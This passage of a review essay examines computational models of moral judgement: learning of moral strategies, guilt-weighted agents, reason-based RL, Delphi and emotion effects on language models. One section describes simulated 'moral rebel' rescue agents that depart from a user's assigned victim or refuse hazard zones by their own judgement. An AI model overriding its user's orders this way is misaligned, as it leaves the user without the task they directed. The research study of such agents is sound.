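When cost-benefit reasoning succeeded, nearly everyone seems to have learned about that strategy. When following rules succeeded, most people's choices were more consistent with learning whether to act. The researchers suggest that this is because there is one cost-benefit strategy but many moral rules. Learning to trust "do not kill" doesn't help when the next dilemma is about fraud. They haven't yet tested this explanation, which would require a series of dilemmas that all involve the same rule.

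They also conclude that at most 5% of people are strict deontologists, because the models without learning were best for only about that many. This conclusion is too strong. In the group where following rules succeeded, a strict deontologist would follow the rule every time and look like a quick learner, so only the other group is informative. The dilemmas were also imaginary, and someone who would never push a real man off a ladder may do it in a story to see what happens.

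### Transfer to convictions and donations

The questionnaire result is more surprising, because psychologists usually treat such scores as stable traits, yet 13 short stories shifted them by about half a standard deviation. The effect on a scale of deontological convictions was smaller, at 0.17 and 0.20 in the second and third experiments. Before each choice, participants also rated how morally right an action was, and the effect on these ratings was weaker than on the choices themselves.

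Participants then divided £200 between two medical charities, knowing that the researchers would carry out one randomly chosen person's decision. One charity promotes trials that deliberately infect healthy volunteers to speed up vaccine research, and the other supports conventional research. In the second experiment, people who had seen cost-benefit reasoning succeed gave the first charity £97.70 on average, compared with £86.73 in the other group. This difference was barely statistically significant, and the overall effect on donations was not significant in the larger third experiment. The effect was clear only when the analysis focused on people whose earlier choices showed strong evidence of learning about strategies.

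Participants may have guessed what the experimenters wanted and answered the questionnaire to match. To rule this out, Maier and colleagues split their fourth experiment into two studies that seemed unrelated. A researcher at one university ran the dilemmas, and a researcher at another ran the questionnaires and donations an average of two hours later. Only 2.4% of participants said they had taken part in a study by the same people before, and the researchers excluded them from the analysis. Participants who had learned about strategies again showed transfer to both questionnaires and to donations.

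This is stronger evidence than a good fit to the 13 choices, because the model's grouping of people by their behaviour in one study predicted how they would differ in another. It doesn't show that the change lasts, since two hours is a short time and almost a quarter of participants started the second study within ten minutes. Moreover, one strategy succeeded every time in the stories, whereas real consequences are mixed and people often never see them.

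The experiments also make the label "utilitarian" harder to apply. A person who follows moral rules because her exceptions to them have backfired scores as deontological on the usual questionnaires, even though she learned to follow the rules from the consequences of breaking them. Maier and colleagues therefore distinguish cost-benefit reasoning, which is a way of deciding, from utilitarianism, which is a view about what makes decisions right. A utilitarian could prefer rules without contradiction if they lead to better results.

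### 125 runaway wagons

The model-based version fitted most of the strategy learners in these experiments better than the model-free version did. Model-free learning should also change gut feelings, but people who had seen rule-breaking end badly felt no worse about imagining a pretend shooting than people who had seen it end well. However, the comparison between the two versions was unfair, because the model-free version learned from the exact ratings and the model-based version only from whether an outcome was good or bad.

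In *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning*, Tahmasebi, Maier and colleagues designed a task to separate these two kinds of learning. They kept the two-step structure of the shock experiment but replaced the first pair of images with a moral dilemma, which 130 people faced 125 times. In the dilemma, a runaway wagon full of explosives and pathogens approaches a junction. On the left track it may poison a reservoir and infect about 100 people with a disease that kills 2% of them. The right track is closed, and a colleague working on it may die. Moral rules favour the left track, since the participant must obey closure signs and shouldn't kill a colleague, while cost-benefit reasoning favours the right, where one person may die instead of about two.

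In 30% of trials, a computer error sends the wagon down the other track. Either track can lead to a good or bad outcome, because the wagon may stay intact or the colleague may escape. The chances drift over time.

Suppose a participant chooses the colleague's track, but an error sends the wagon to the reservoir and nobody is harmed. Model-free learning credits the choice she made. With a learning rate of 0.5 and all values starting at 0, the model-free value of the cost-benefit choice rises to 0.5 and the value of the rule choice stays at 0.

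Model-based learning raises the reservoir's value to 0.5, then calculates the value of each choice from where the wagon would probably go. The cost-benefit choice leads to the reservoir 30% of the time, so it is worth 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The rule choice leads there 70% of the time, so it is worth 0.35. The two methods therefore give opposite choices the higher value for the next trial. The model averages the two methods' values, with a weight w on the model-based ones. In this example, the participant favours the cost-benefit choice again unless w is above about 0.71.

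Most participants seemed to use both kinds of learning, and the average w was 0.45, but the effects on behaviour were small. After the wagon went where they had sent it, participants repeated their choice 90% of the time if the outcome was good and 87% if it was bad. After an error, the outcome made almost no difference. Participants mostly chose the same track again, and the model has no term for that habit, unlike the model for the shock experiment.

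Since every trial used the same dilemma, the participants may have learned about a track, or even a key on the keyboard, instead of a moral strategy. Tahmasebi and colleagues say that they can't rule this out and are working on versions with changing scenarios. The experiments with 13 different dilemmas give good evidence that people learn about moral strategies, and the wagon task gives some evidence that moral choices draw on both learning methods, but no single experiment has yet shown both findings.

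### Why a limited mind would mix strategies

These experiments show that people switch between rules and calculation, but not whether switching is sensible. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) argues that it is, based on the amount of computation that prediction requires. An agent predicting the consequences of an action has to decide how many people and relationships to track, which the paper calls breadth, and how many steps ahead to look, which it calls depth. Both use the same limited supply of computation.

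In their simplest model, the cost is

Cost = α × breadth + β × breadth × depth^p

The first term measures the resources needed to represent the situation, and the second measures those needed to simulate it. If α, β and p are all 1 and the budget is 60, an agent that tracks 5 people and links can look 11 steps ahead, while one that tracks 20 can look only 2 steps ahead.

Looking too few steps ahead can reverse a verdict. In one example, a moderator of an online network can sanction either two extremists or those two and a well-connected user who links them to the moderates. Higher scores are better. Over two steps, sanctioning all three users scores −0.09 and sanctioning only the extremists scores −0.30. Over ten steps, the scores are −0.72 and −0.58, so sanctioning only the extremists is better. Sanctioning the well-connected user stops the spread of extreme views at once, but it also causes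 resentment, which spreads slowly through all of that user's contacts.

On this view, ethical theories are different ways of allocating the computational budget. A utilitarian devotes it to breadth. A deontologist saves computation by ruling out forbidden actions before comparing the rest. Someone who acts from good habits doesn't look ahead and relies on learned responses, which is close to model-free learning. A case for mixed strategies follows easily, although Kanwal and colleagues don't argue for them outright. An agent that can choose its strategy case by case can do at least as well as one that always uses the same strategy, because it can choose that strategy every time.

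However, the model doesn't count the computation needed to choose a strategy. An agent that had to analyse each case to find out whether it was worth analysing would save no computation. Learning from past outcomes is one way to avoid this problem, since looking up a stored estimate of how well rules have worked takes little computation.

A deontologist would have a more basic objection to the framework, which judges every strategy by how much less total welfare it produces than an agent of unlimited capacity would. Kanwal and colleagues say they take no side between moral values, but this standard treats rules as shortcuts to good consequences. A deontologist who thinks it is wrong to kill one person to save five would still think so with unlimited time to deliberate. The paper is purely theoretical and includes no data on people's moral judgements.

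### A guilt weight for artificial agents

Programmers can use the same learning methods for artificial agents and add a moral emotion by changing the reward. In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, Mehta and Shah (2026) trained pairs of simulated agents that lose reward when they gamble and their partner does badly. Designers usually set the size of such a penalty by hand, as with the guilt variable in Ronald Arkin's designs for military robots. Mehta and Shah wanted to take the penalty's size from human data.

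Mehta and Shah estimated the guilt weight from happiness ratings, rather than brain signals, collected in a brain-imaging study of 40 people. In the scanner, participants chose between a safe payment and a lottery, sometimes for themselves alone and sometimes for a partner as well, and rated their happiness from 0 to 100 every few trials. Mehta and Shah estimated how much a partner's bad result lowered a participant's happiness when the participant had made the choice, then subtracted the drop when the partner had made it. They used the difference, 1.118 points, as the guilt weight.

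During training, an agent that chooses the lottery receives a guilt penalty of 1.118 times its partner's shortfall, which is how far the partner's payment falls below the lottery's average. If a lottery pays 30 or 0 with equal chances and the partner gets 0, the shortfall is 15 and the penalty is about 16.8. This happens half the time, so guilt lowers the agent's average reward from the lottery by about 8.4 points. The agent should therefore choose the lottery only when the safe payment is below 6.6, whereas a selfish agent should choose it whenever the safe payment is below 15.

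| Guilt weight | Share of safe choices |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 15% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 1.118 | 46% |
| People in the scanner | 48% |

The agents with the estimated weight came closest to the human figure, and Mehta and Shah conclude that researchers can use human data to set the size of a moral penalty. The evidence for this is very weak. The standard error is 7.39, more than six times the estimate of 1.118, so the data are compatible with no guilt and with every other weight in the table. The units also don't match, because the estimate is in happiness points per bad result in the human data but multiplies money in the simulation. A person who feels one point less happy would not necessarily give up one point of payment for each point her partner lost.

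The match is also easy to achieve. An agent that tossed a coin would choose the safe option 50% of the time, which is closer to the human rate of 48% than any trained agent came. A better test would check whether agents and people gamble on the same lotteries. Mehta and Shah trained each kind of agent only once and tried no weight above 1.118, so a slightly larger weight chosen by hand might have done better. Measuring the weight is a good idea, but on this evidence the measured value is no better justified than one set by hand.

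### What explicit rules add

*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) describes a reason-based agent that receives more informative feedback than a numerical reward alone, which doesn't show an agent what it did wrong. The agent must carry a package across a narrow bridge where people are walking, and it might knock them into the river. Others fall in by themselves and drown unless the agent rescues them.

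The agent starts with no moral rules and may ignore a drowning person. A "moral judge" then tells it that the person in the water was a reason to attempt a rescue, and the agent stores the rule "if someone is in the water, rescue them". Similar feedback can teach it that a person on the bridge is a reason not to push forward. If the agent can't obey both rules, further feedback tells it which has priority. The rules therefore work like prima facie duties. Separate parts of the program carry out the rules, one trained to perform rescues and another that can block forbidden movements.

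Rules have an advantage over model-free learning because a rule applies wherever its condition holds. A punished model-free agent would learn that continuing its delivery was bad in that situation. The reason-based agent would attempt a rescue anywhere in the river, and someone could read its list of rules to find out why. MedEthEx also learned readable rules from cases, but it only gave advice, whereas this agent has to act on its rules over many steps while pursuing another goal.

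Dargasz tested a prototype only in simulation, where it learned its duties and acted on them. The judge was a program with fixed rules, so the experiments show that the agent can recover rules somebody has already written. They don't show that it would learn good rules from people, who might disagree or give the wrong reason. The agent's rules also leave out consequences and how likely they are. If rescue always took priority, the agent would push one person off the bridge to reach another in the water, however poor the chances of saving either.

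*Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) combines rules and consequences in the same agent and measures what each contributes. The agents drive a rescue vehicle across a grid with five victims, each of whom can be picked up only within 45 units of time. A user assigns the agent one victim, and the paper examines when the agent should depart from this order. Some cells are hazard zones, which the agent should avoid according to a moral norm.

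There are five kinds of agent. The amoral agent goes to the assigned victim. The utilitarian agent makes a detour for any nearby victim if this raises its score. The score gives 100 points for each person rescued and 50 for each person on board, and subtracts points for deaths, hazards and time. The deontic agent goes to the assigned victim as ordered but keeps out of hazard zones. The combined agent makes detours and keeps out of hazard zones. The dutiful agent does the same, but makes a detour only if it can still reach the assigned victim in time.

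Each agent went through the same 1,000 random scenarios. In one version of the test, hazard zones did not slow the vehicle down, so entering them broke the norm but had no practical drawback. In this version, the amoral agent rescued the assigned victim every time, the deontic and dutiful agents 81% of the time, the utilitarian agent 63% and the combined agent 51%. Adding a deontological rule to the utilitarian agent therefore made it less reliable at its assigned task. Adding the commitment to the assigned victim as well made it more reliable than the utilitarian agent and raised the average number of people rescued from 1.36 to 1.54.

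The duty to one person saved more people in total because the score covers only the next pickup. Taking a nearby victim on board earns 50 points and loses a few for time, so the agent nearly always does it, even if the assigned victim will die later as a result. A planner that compared whole missions by the number of people rescued could never rescue fewer people than the dutiful agent, because it could always copy that agent's route. The duty makes up for the score's short horizon, which is the use that Kanwal and colleagues see for rules in general.

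The norm against hazards led to more failures. The deontic and dutiful agents failed in about 19% of scenarios where the amoral agent succeeded. In most of these failures, the agents probably left an assigned victim inside a hazard zone, since five zones of 16 cells cover up to a fifth of the 400-cell grid. Many people would expect a rescue vehicle to enter the zone. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues counted completed tasks, rescues and broken norms in a simulation, but did not ask anyone which agent had behaved best.

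## Learning from large collections of human verdicts, 2018 to 2026

Researchers tested MoralDM on only 16 scenarios and Pontier and Hoorn's reasoner on six. The Moral Machine website supplied far more cases by asking visitors which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. By October 2017, more than 3 million people had given over 30 million answers. With this much data, researchers could fit a model to some of the answers, test it on the rest and measure how much each component improved its accuracy.

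### Estimating what each person values

A Moral Machine session consists of 13 scenarios, in which the car can stay on course or swerve. The possible victims are drawn from twenty characters, including a girl, an old man, a doctor, a criminal and a dog. Some are passengers and others are pedestrians, who may be crossing on a red light.

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, replaced the characters with 18 abstract features, such as "young", "old", "female" and "doctor". Each respondent has a weight for every feature, and the value of an outcome is the sum of the feature weights of all the characters it saves. The model converts the values of the two outcomes into a probability of swerving, using the same standard formula as Maier and colleagues' model with τ set to 1.

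Suppose someone's weight is 1.6 for "young", 0.7 for "old" and 0 for everything else (invented numbers). Swerving would save one girl, worth 1.6, and staying on course would save two old men, worth 1.4 together. The difference is 0.2, so the model predicts a 55% chance that this person will choose to swerve. Because the weights are for features such as "young", the person's answers about boys also help to predict their answers about girls.

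A single session is too short to determine 18 weights reliably. Kim and colleagues therefore treat each person as a member of a group, such as a country, and assume that the members' weights vary around the group's average. The model also learns which weights tend to go together. People who value infants highly, for example, probably value pregnant women highly too. The estimate for a new person starts near the group's average and moves away from it as she gives more answers.

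To test this, the researchers selected 10,000 people at random and drew samples of 4 to 128 from them. They fitted the model to each person's first eight answers and predicted the last five. They plotted the accuracy but did not state percentages. Accuracy improved as the sample grew, so other people's answers help to predict what a given person will choose. A version that treated every person separately could not improve in this way. The full model also did better than a version with one set of weights for everybody.

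Kim and colleagues then tested the model against response times, which they had not used to fit it. Among 1,727 visitors from the United States, answers were slowest when the model's predicted probability of swerving was near 50%. This fits Christensen and Gomila's account of slow answers as a sign of conflict.

The model adds up values, but it is not utilitarian, because it can weigh equal benefits differently depending on who receives them. If a person would rather save a doctor than a homeless man, the model of that person's judgements gives doctors a higher weight.

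### The best reachable accuracy

No model can predict every answer correctly, because people disagree. If 60% of visitors choose to swerve in some dilemma, a model given only the dilemma can predict at most 60% of their answers correctly. A score of 75% might therefore be poor or close to the best possible, depending on how much people disagree.

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, estimated what is achievable with a neural network. They used 15.2 million Moral Machine decisions in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians, and compared the network with three simple models:

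- The utilitarian model gives each kind of character a value and adds up the values on each side.
- The deontological model ignores who the pedestrians are. It penalises a side if the car would have to swerve to save it, and if the pedestrians on it are crossing illegally.
- The hybrid model adds the values and the penalties together.

The hybrid has 22 adjustable parameters, while the neural network has over 3,000. The network takes the same facts about each dilemma as input but has no built-in theory about how to combine them.

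The researchers fitted every model to about 80% of the dilemmas and tested it on the rest, so the held-out dilemmas were new combinations of characters and circumstances. This is harder than the 153-person test of Moral Coppélia, where the held-out participants answered questions about the same four crimes.

| Model | Correct on held-out dilemmas |
|---|---|
| Deontological | 63.0% |
| Utilitarian | 71.9% |
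| Hybrid | 75.6% |
| Hybrid with six added comparisons | 76.0% |
| With further comparisons | 76.4% |
| With two-way combinations | 76.4% |
| With three-way combinations | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |

The network beat the utilitarian model by 4.9 percentage points. Adding two penalties to the utilitarian model gained 3.7 of those points, about three-quarters of the possible improvement. This is much better evidence for combining the two kinds of rule than a match with the trolley pair, because the penalties could have failed to help on new dilemmas.

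Agrawal and colleagues also give an "empirical upper bound" of 80.4%, the score of a table that stores how people answered each dilemma. But they calculated this score on the same answers that went into the table, so for dilemmas that few people answered, it reflects chance variation as well as real preferences. The network's 76.8% is a more realistic target, although a better network might exceed it.

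The network could serve as a target only because the collection was so large. When the researchers trained it on small samples, it did worse than the simple models, which performed well with little data.

### Searching the gap for missing features

In a large collection of verdicts, a model's worst errors can be a misleading guide to improving it. In the hybrid's worst case, a car is heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, and could hit a dog and three cats instead. The data show 649 answers, over 99% of them in favour of killing the people. In 44 similar dilemmas, only 11% to 26% of answers were. Chance could hardly produce such a gap among 649 independent answers, so the record is probably wrong, perhaps because one visitor repeated the same answer. Adding a feature to the model to fit this figure would mean explaining a preference that does not exist.

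The neural network also learns from similar dilemmas, and it predicted a share of 17%. Agrawal and colleagues therefore compared the hybrid with the network's predictions instead of with the raw data. They call the method scientific regret minimisation because they use it to look only for errors that a better model would have avoided.

The largest gaps of this kind involved a person crossing illegally in front of the car and an animal crossing legally on the other side. The hybrid penalised saving the person both because it required a swerve and because the person was crossing illegally, and together these penalties outweighed the difference in value between a person and an animal. In one such dilemma, the hybrid predicted that 70% of people would let the car hit the person. The network predicted 27%, and the actual figure was 30%.

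In response, the researchers added a rule that humans take priority over animals. After finding another group of errors, they added a rule favouring the young over the old. The Moral Machine's designers had built six comparisons into the dilemmas, including these two, so the researchers added the other four: fit or fat, more or fewer, female or male, and high or low status. In later rounds, they separated pregnant women and doctors from other people, divided age more finely and added combinations, such as a car heading for humans who are crossing illegally when animals are on the other side.

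An automatic search that started with 1,562 features, including every two- and three-way combination of the hybrid's inputs, did less well and never got above 75.9%. No combination of two or three inputs can express "humans against animals", because it depends on all twenty characters at once.

Few of the added features are deontological principles, although Agrawal and colleagues call them that. A rule that humans come before animals may qualify. But a utilitarian rule already favours the larger group, and hardly anyone believes in a duty to save fit people before overweight people. The last 1.2 points of accuracy show that people's preferences interact, but don't show that people follow a long list of duties.

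Because the researchers had searched the data for patterns, they tested three of their findings in new experiments with 2,086 people, registering their predictions beforehand. One finding was that people favour humans over animals less strongly when the human is a criminal. When the car was heading for a man who was crossing legally, 89% of participants saved him rather than a dog, but only 65% did so if he was a criminal. Another was that, at crossings without a signal, participants treated a person in the car's path almost as if he were crossing illegally if he belonged to a group they valued less, such as men compared with women. They gave a woman in the same position more benefit of the doubt.

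The experiment on children is harder to interpret. In the Moral Machine data, people were more forgiving of an illegal crossing if no adult was with the child. When the car was heading for the younger side, 64% saved a boy on his own rather than an old man, but only 52% saved the younger side if each side also had an adult. Agrawal and colleagues report that the experiment mostly confirmed this, but the printed figures show the reverse, with 64% without an adult and 71% with one. Either the column headings are swapped or the effect changed direction.

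None of these models has a term for emotion, yet the best of them matches the neural network. However, every dilemma in the collection is closer to the switch case than to the footbridge case, because the car kills the victims and nobody has to push anyone. The data therefore can't show whether a model of the footbridge case needs a term for emotion.

Models that weigh outcomes and penalise rule-breaking may also leave out another kind of moral reasoning, in which people ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, asked 301 people to judge 25 reasons for cutting in line at a deli, a bathroom or an airport, such as having dropped a spoon or urgently needing sugar because of diabetes. Participants also estimated how much the act would help or harm the people involved, and how things would go if everyone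 in that situation cut in line. The last estimate correlated most strongly with the verdict, while the benefit to the person cutting in had no detectable effect. The researchers drew the results as a network in which the situation affects the estimates and the estimates affect the verdict. The network also has a direct link from location to verdict, which represents quick rule-following, because people judged the airport differently from the other two places. The researchers chose the links using significance tests, which don't show how well the network would predict verdicts on a new reason.

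### Delphi and 1.7 million verdicts

Moral Machine models receive a list of characters and circumstances, so they can't judge a case outside that format. Delphi, a program from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, accepts almost any short description in English. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues described it in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) and released it with a public demonstration that received over four million queries. Their revised account, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), adds a version of Delphi with stated moral rules.

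Delphi is a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text, and has 11 billion adjustable weights. Its developers took a model already trained to answer common-sense questions and trained it further on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million verdicts on everyday situations. Most of the verdicts came from educated, white crowdworkers in the United States.

Adding a few words can change the model's output. It returns "it's wrong" for "killing a bear", "it's okay" for "killing a bear to save a child", and "it's wrong" for "killing a bear to please a child", although no programmer wrote rules about bears, children or justifications.

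Delphi matched crowdworkers' verdicts on 92.8% of held-out examples from the Norm Bank. This figure isn't comparable to the 77% that models reached on the Moral Machine, because the Norm Bank includes questions on which most people agree, such as whether helping a friend is good, while many of the Moral Machine's dilemmas divide people.

General language models did worse than Delphi on the Norm Bank. GPT-3, from 2020, was right 60.2% of the time, and GPT-4, from 2023, 79.5%. Jiang and colleagues conclude that language models need explicit moral teaching, but Delphi had learned from a vast number of verdicts in the same collection, while these models were given no examples in their prompts. With 30 examples, GPT-3 improved to 82.8%, so a large part of its disadvantage probably came from unfamiliarity with the task and the labels. Delphi needed only 0.1% of its training examples to reach 86.9%.

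A more demanding test used 259 new situations in which the researchers gradually added context to simple acts. Whenever the context made the human verdict more or less favourable, Delphi's output moved in the same direction. The size of the change also matched in 74.5% of cases.

Delphi's errors were stranger than those a person would make. Social media users began posting examples almost as soon as it was public, according to *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022). *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* quotes two that Delphi's designers had reported. Delphi labelled "performing genocide" as "wrong", but as "okay" when "if it creates jobs" was added. It labelled torturing a cat in secret as "cruel", but as "okay" when "if others don't see it" was added. The training data presumably contained many cases in which a good purpose excuses a minor wrong and few about genocide.

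The researchers also measured social bias by combining 38 human rights with 213 groups of people, in statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of these statements overall and about 6% of those about groups defined by wealth or class. When the statements said that people *should* have the right, it rejected only 0.2% overall. Part of the apparent bias may therefore come from Delphi reading the original wording as a description of the world.

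### Adding stated rules to Delphi

*Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments* had already proposed, as a next step, adding ethical or legal rules to a bottom-up model to make it a hybrid. Jiang and colleagues tried two top-down methods of correcting Delphi.

The simpler one, Delphi+, contains no rules. The researchers picked queries that Delphi had got wrong in the public demonstration, collected crowdworkers' verdicts on them and retrained the model. This lowered the share of rejected rights from 1.3% to 0.7%, and from 0.2% to 0.1% with the "should" wording. The choice of topics is the only top-down element, because the verdicts still come from crowdworkers.

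DelphiHybrid contains ten stated rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert's account of common morality, including a rule against killing. The program breaks an event into parts, has another language model rephrase it, and collects Delphi's verdicts on the event, the parts and the paraphrases. Next, it searches for morally important terms, such as killing, pain or breaking the law, and adds the verdicts of the matching rules. Links between the verdicts mark which must agree and which contradict each other. Finally, a solver looks for the answer that satisfies as many of these constraints as possible.

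Delphi might judge the genocide that creates jobs "okay" in the original wording but "wrong" when it is paraphrased as "killing a whole people to create employment". Both descriptions refer to the same act, so the verdicts contradict each other, and with one vote on each side the solver has no basis for choosing between them. The rule against killing adds a second vote for "wrong", so the solver discards "okay". A reader can also see which verdict the solver discarded and why, which is impossible with Delphi alone.

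In this simplified example, where all verdicts count equally, the rule works like a prima facie duty because enough opposing verdicts could outvote it. The designers' illustration, "shooting a bear to save your child", shows that a killing does not determine the output by itself. Shooting the bear counts as negative and saving the child as positive, and the final output is "neutral".

DelphiHybrid therefore combines a bottom-up network with top-down rules, as Wallach and colleagues recommended, but it has no utilitarian rule in the strict sense. Its verdicts are positive, neutral or negative, so the graph can't represent how many jobs the genocide would create or how many people it would kill. The model also has no variable for emotion.

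Better training data or better rules would not settle whether agreement with the majority is the right standard for a model. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* defends learning from crowds, but only on questions that ordinary people usually answer well, because combining many opinions then cancels out individual mistakes. On this view, the Moral Machine was a poor source of verdicts to learn from because its dilemmas are complex and controversial, and a model that predicted the majority perfectly might still give bad advice. This objection doesn't matter to a psychologist who only wants to predict the majority.

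### Emotional wording and language models

General language models such as GPT-5.1 also give moral verdicts, although nobody built them as hybrids. They have no separate utilitarian or emotional component that researchers could switch off, so researchers can only change the input text and see whether the verdict changes.

In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) took 4,678 situations from a web forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, choosing ones on which people's moral views differ. GPT-5.1 wrote two versions of each, one with a positive emotion and one with a negative one. For example, "buying a purebred puppy from a reputable breeder instead of adopting from a shelter" became "Feeling joy, I am buying a purebred puppy…" and "Feeling remorse, I am buying a purebred puppy…". Seven models then rated every version from 1 (a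 clear moral violation) to 7 (entirely acceptable or praiseworthy).

Four people rated all three versions of 100 randomly chosen situations. The table gives the average change from the original version.

| Rated by | Positive emotion | Negative emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (2025) | +1.21 | −1.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | +0.92 | −0.52 |
| GPT-OSS-20B (2025) | +0.79 | +0.12 |
| Qwen3-30B (2025) | +0.64 | +0.15 |
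| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | +0.47 | −0.45 |
| GPT-5.1 (2025) | +0.12 | −0.24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (2025) | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Four people | +0.20 | +0.25 |

Only four of the seven models fit Saim and Jiang's summary that positive emotions raise acceptability and negative emotions lower it. The two smallest models shifted most with positive emotions, and the two most capable ones, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, hardly shifted. Every model in the study dates from 2024 or 2025, so the stronger models of late 2026 may not show the larger shifts.

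The researchers also used 1,008 claims about what people deserve, in groups of four that differ by a few words. For instance, it is reasonable to expect your boyfriend to take you to dinner because it's your anniversary, but not because you cheated on him. Adding the same emotion to all four claims sometimes led models to rate the unreasonable ones higher, on average, than the reasonable ones. Llama 3.1 8B did this in up to 20% of the groups, but GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash did so in only 3% to 4%.

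Part of the shift may come from the rewriting, since the original puppy sentence has no "I" and both new versions do. Comparing them with a neutral version, such as "I am buying a purebred puppy", would show how much the emotion itself contributed.

Saim and Jiang conclude that humans don't show the models' systematic shifts, but their four human raters are too few to establish this. One raised her ratings by 0.85 points when the emotion was negative, and without her the average change would be only 0.04. Another showed the same pattern as most of the models. The human shifts are also close in size to GPT-5.1's, and the clearest difference is the direction of the response to negative emotions. Saim and Jiang also cite a 2025 study by Sachdeva and van Nuenen in which models had the opposite problem, overlooking emotional cues that human raters used.

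### Whose emotion it is

In these experiments, the emotion belongs to the narrator who describes the act, not to the judge, and it can be a legitimate reason to change the verdict. Someone who feels remorse probably knows she has done something questionable, while someone who acts out of anger may have a worse motive than the bare description suggests. The detailed results fit this explanation. Remorse raised the models' ratings although it is a negative emotion, and relief could lower them, perhaps because it suggests the narrator expected to get into trouble.

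Saim and Jiang interpret their findings through a theory about how people use feelings as information when they judge. That theory mainly concerns the judge's own mood, which experimenters tried to change by seating participants at a messy desk. Changing the story is a different kind of experiment, much like changing whether a pedestrian is crossing legally.

Emotions regulate Moral Coppélia's choices in a stronger sense, because changing the agent's desired level of fear can change what it does in the same situation. To show something similar in a language model, researchers would have to find internal activity that corresponds to an emotion, raise or lower it without changing the text, and observe a consistent change in the verdicts. Saim and Jiang cite a study that detected information about sentiment inside Llama models. This shows that the models pick up the emotional tone of a text,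 as any good reader must, but not that the tone affects them as a mood would.

### Groups of language models

A language model can also give different verdicts depending on whether it answers alone or after a discussion. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, had two or three copies of a model discuss a dilemma for six rounds and try to agree. Each copy then rated how acceptable the act was, from 1 to 7. The researchers compared these ratings with those the same model gave when working alone. They tested Qwen2.5-32B and Llama 3.3 70B from 2024, and QwQ, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B from 2025.

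In personal dilemmas, such as the footbridge case, the groups rated the harm as more acceptable. Across all models, discussion multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 1.8. The effect was strongest for Gemma 3, where the odds rose by a factor of about 5.2, while for GPT-4.1 it was reliable only in groups of three. Ratings of impersonal dilemmas did not change significantly.

Human groups also become more utilitarian when they discuss such dilemmas, but their members start with different opinions. Each group here consisted of copies of one model, so the shift did not come from pooling different views. Exchanging arguments may have caused the shift, or the additional reasoning alone may have, since a group produces much more text before its final rating. Having a single model reconsider its own answer six times would help to distinguish these two explanations.

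Keshmirian and colleagues' explanation for the shift is less convincing than the shift itself. They used both parts of the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which measure willingness to harm some people for the greater good and equal concern for everyone, and report that groups became more impartial overall. But in their table of results for individual models, impartiality scores fall in five of the six, while scores for accepting harm rise in five of the six. Unless the signs in the table are reversed, most of the groups became more willing to sacrifice someone without becoming more concerned for everyone's welfare, although utilitarianism calls for both.
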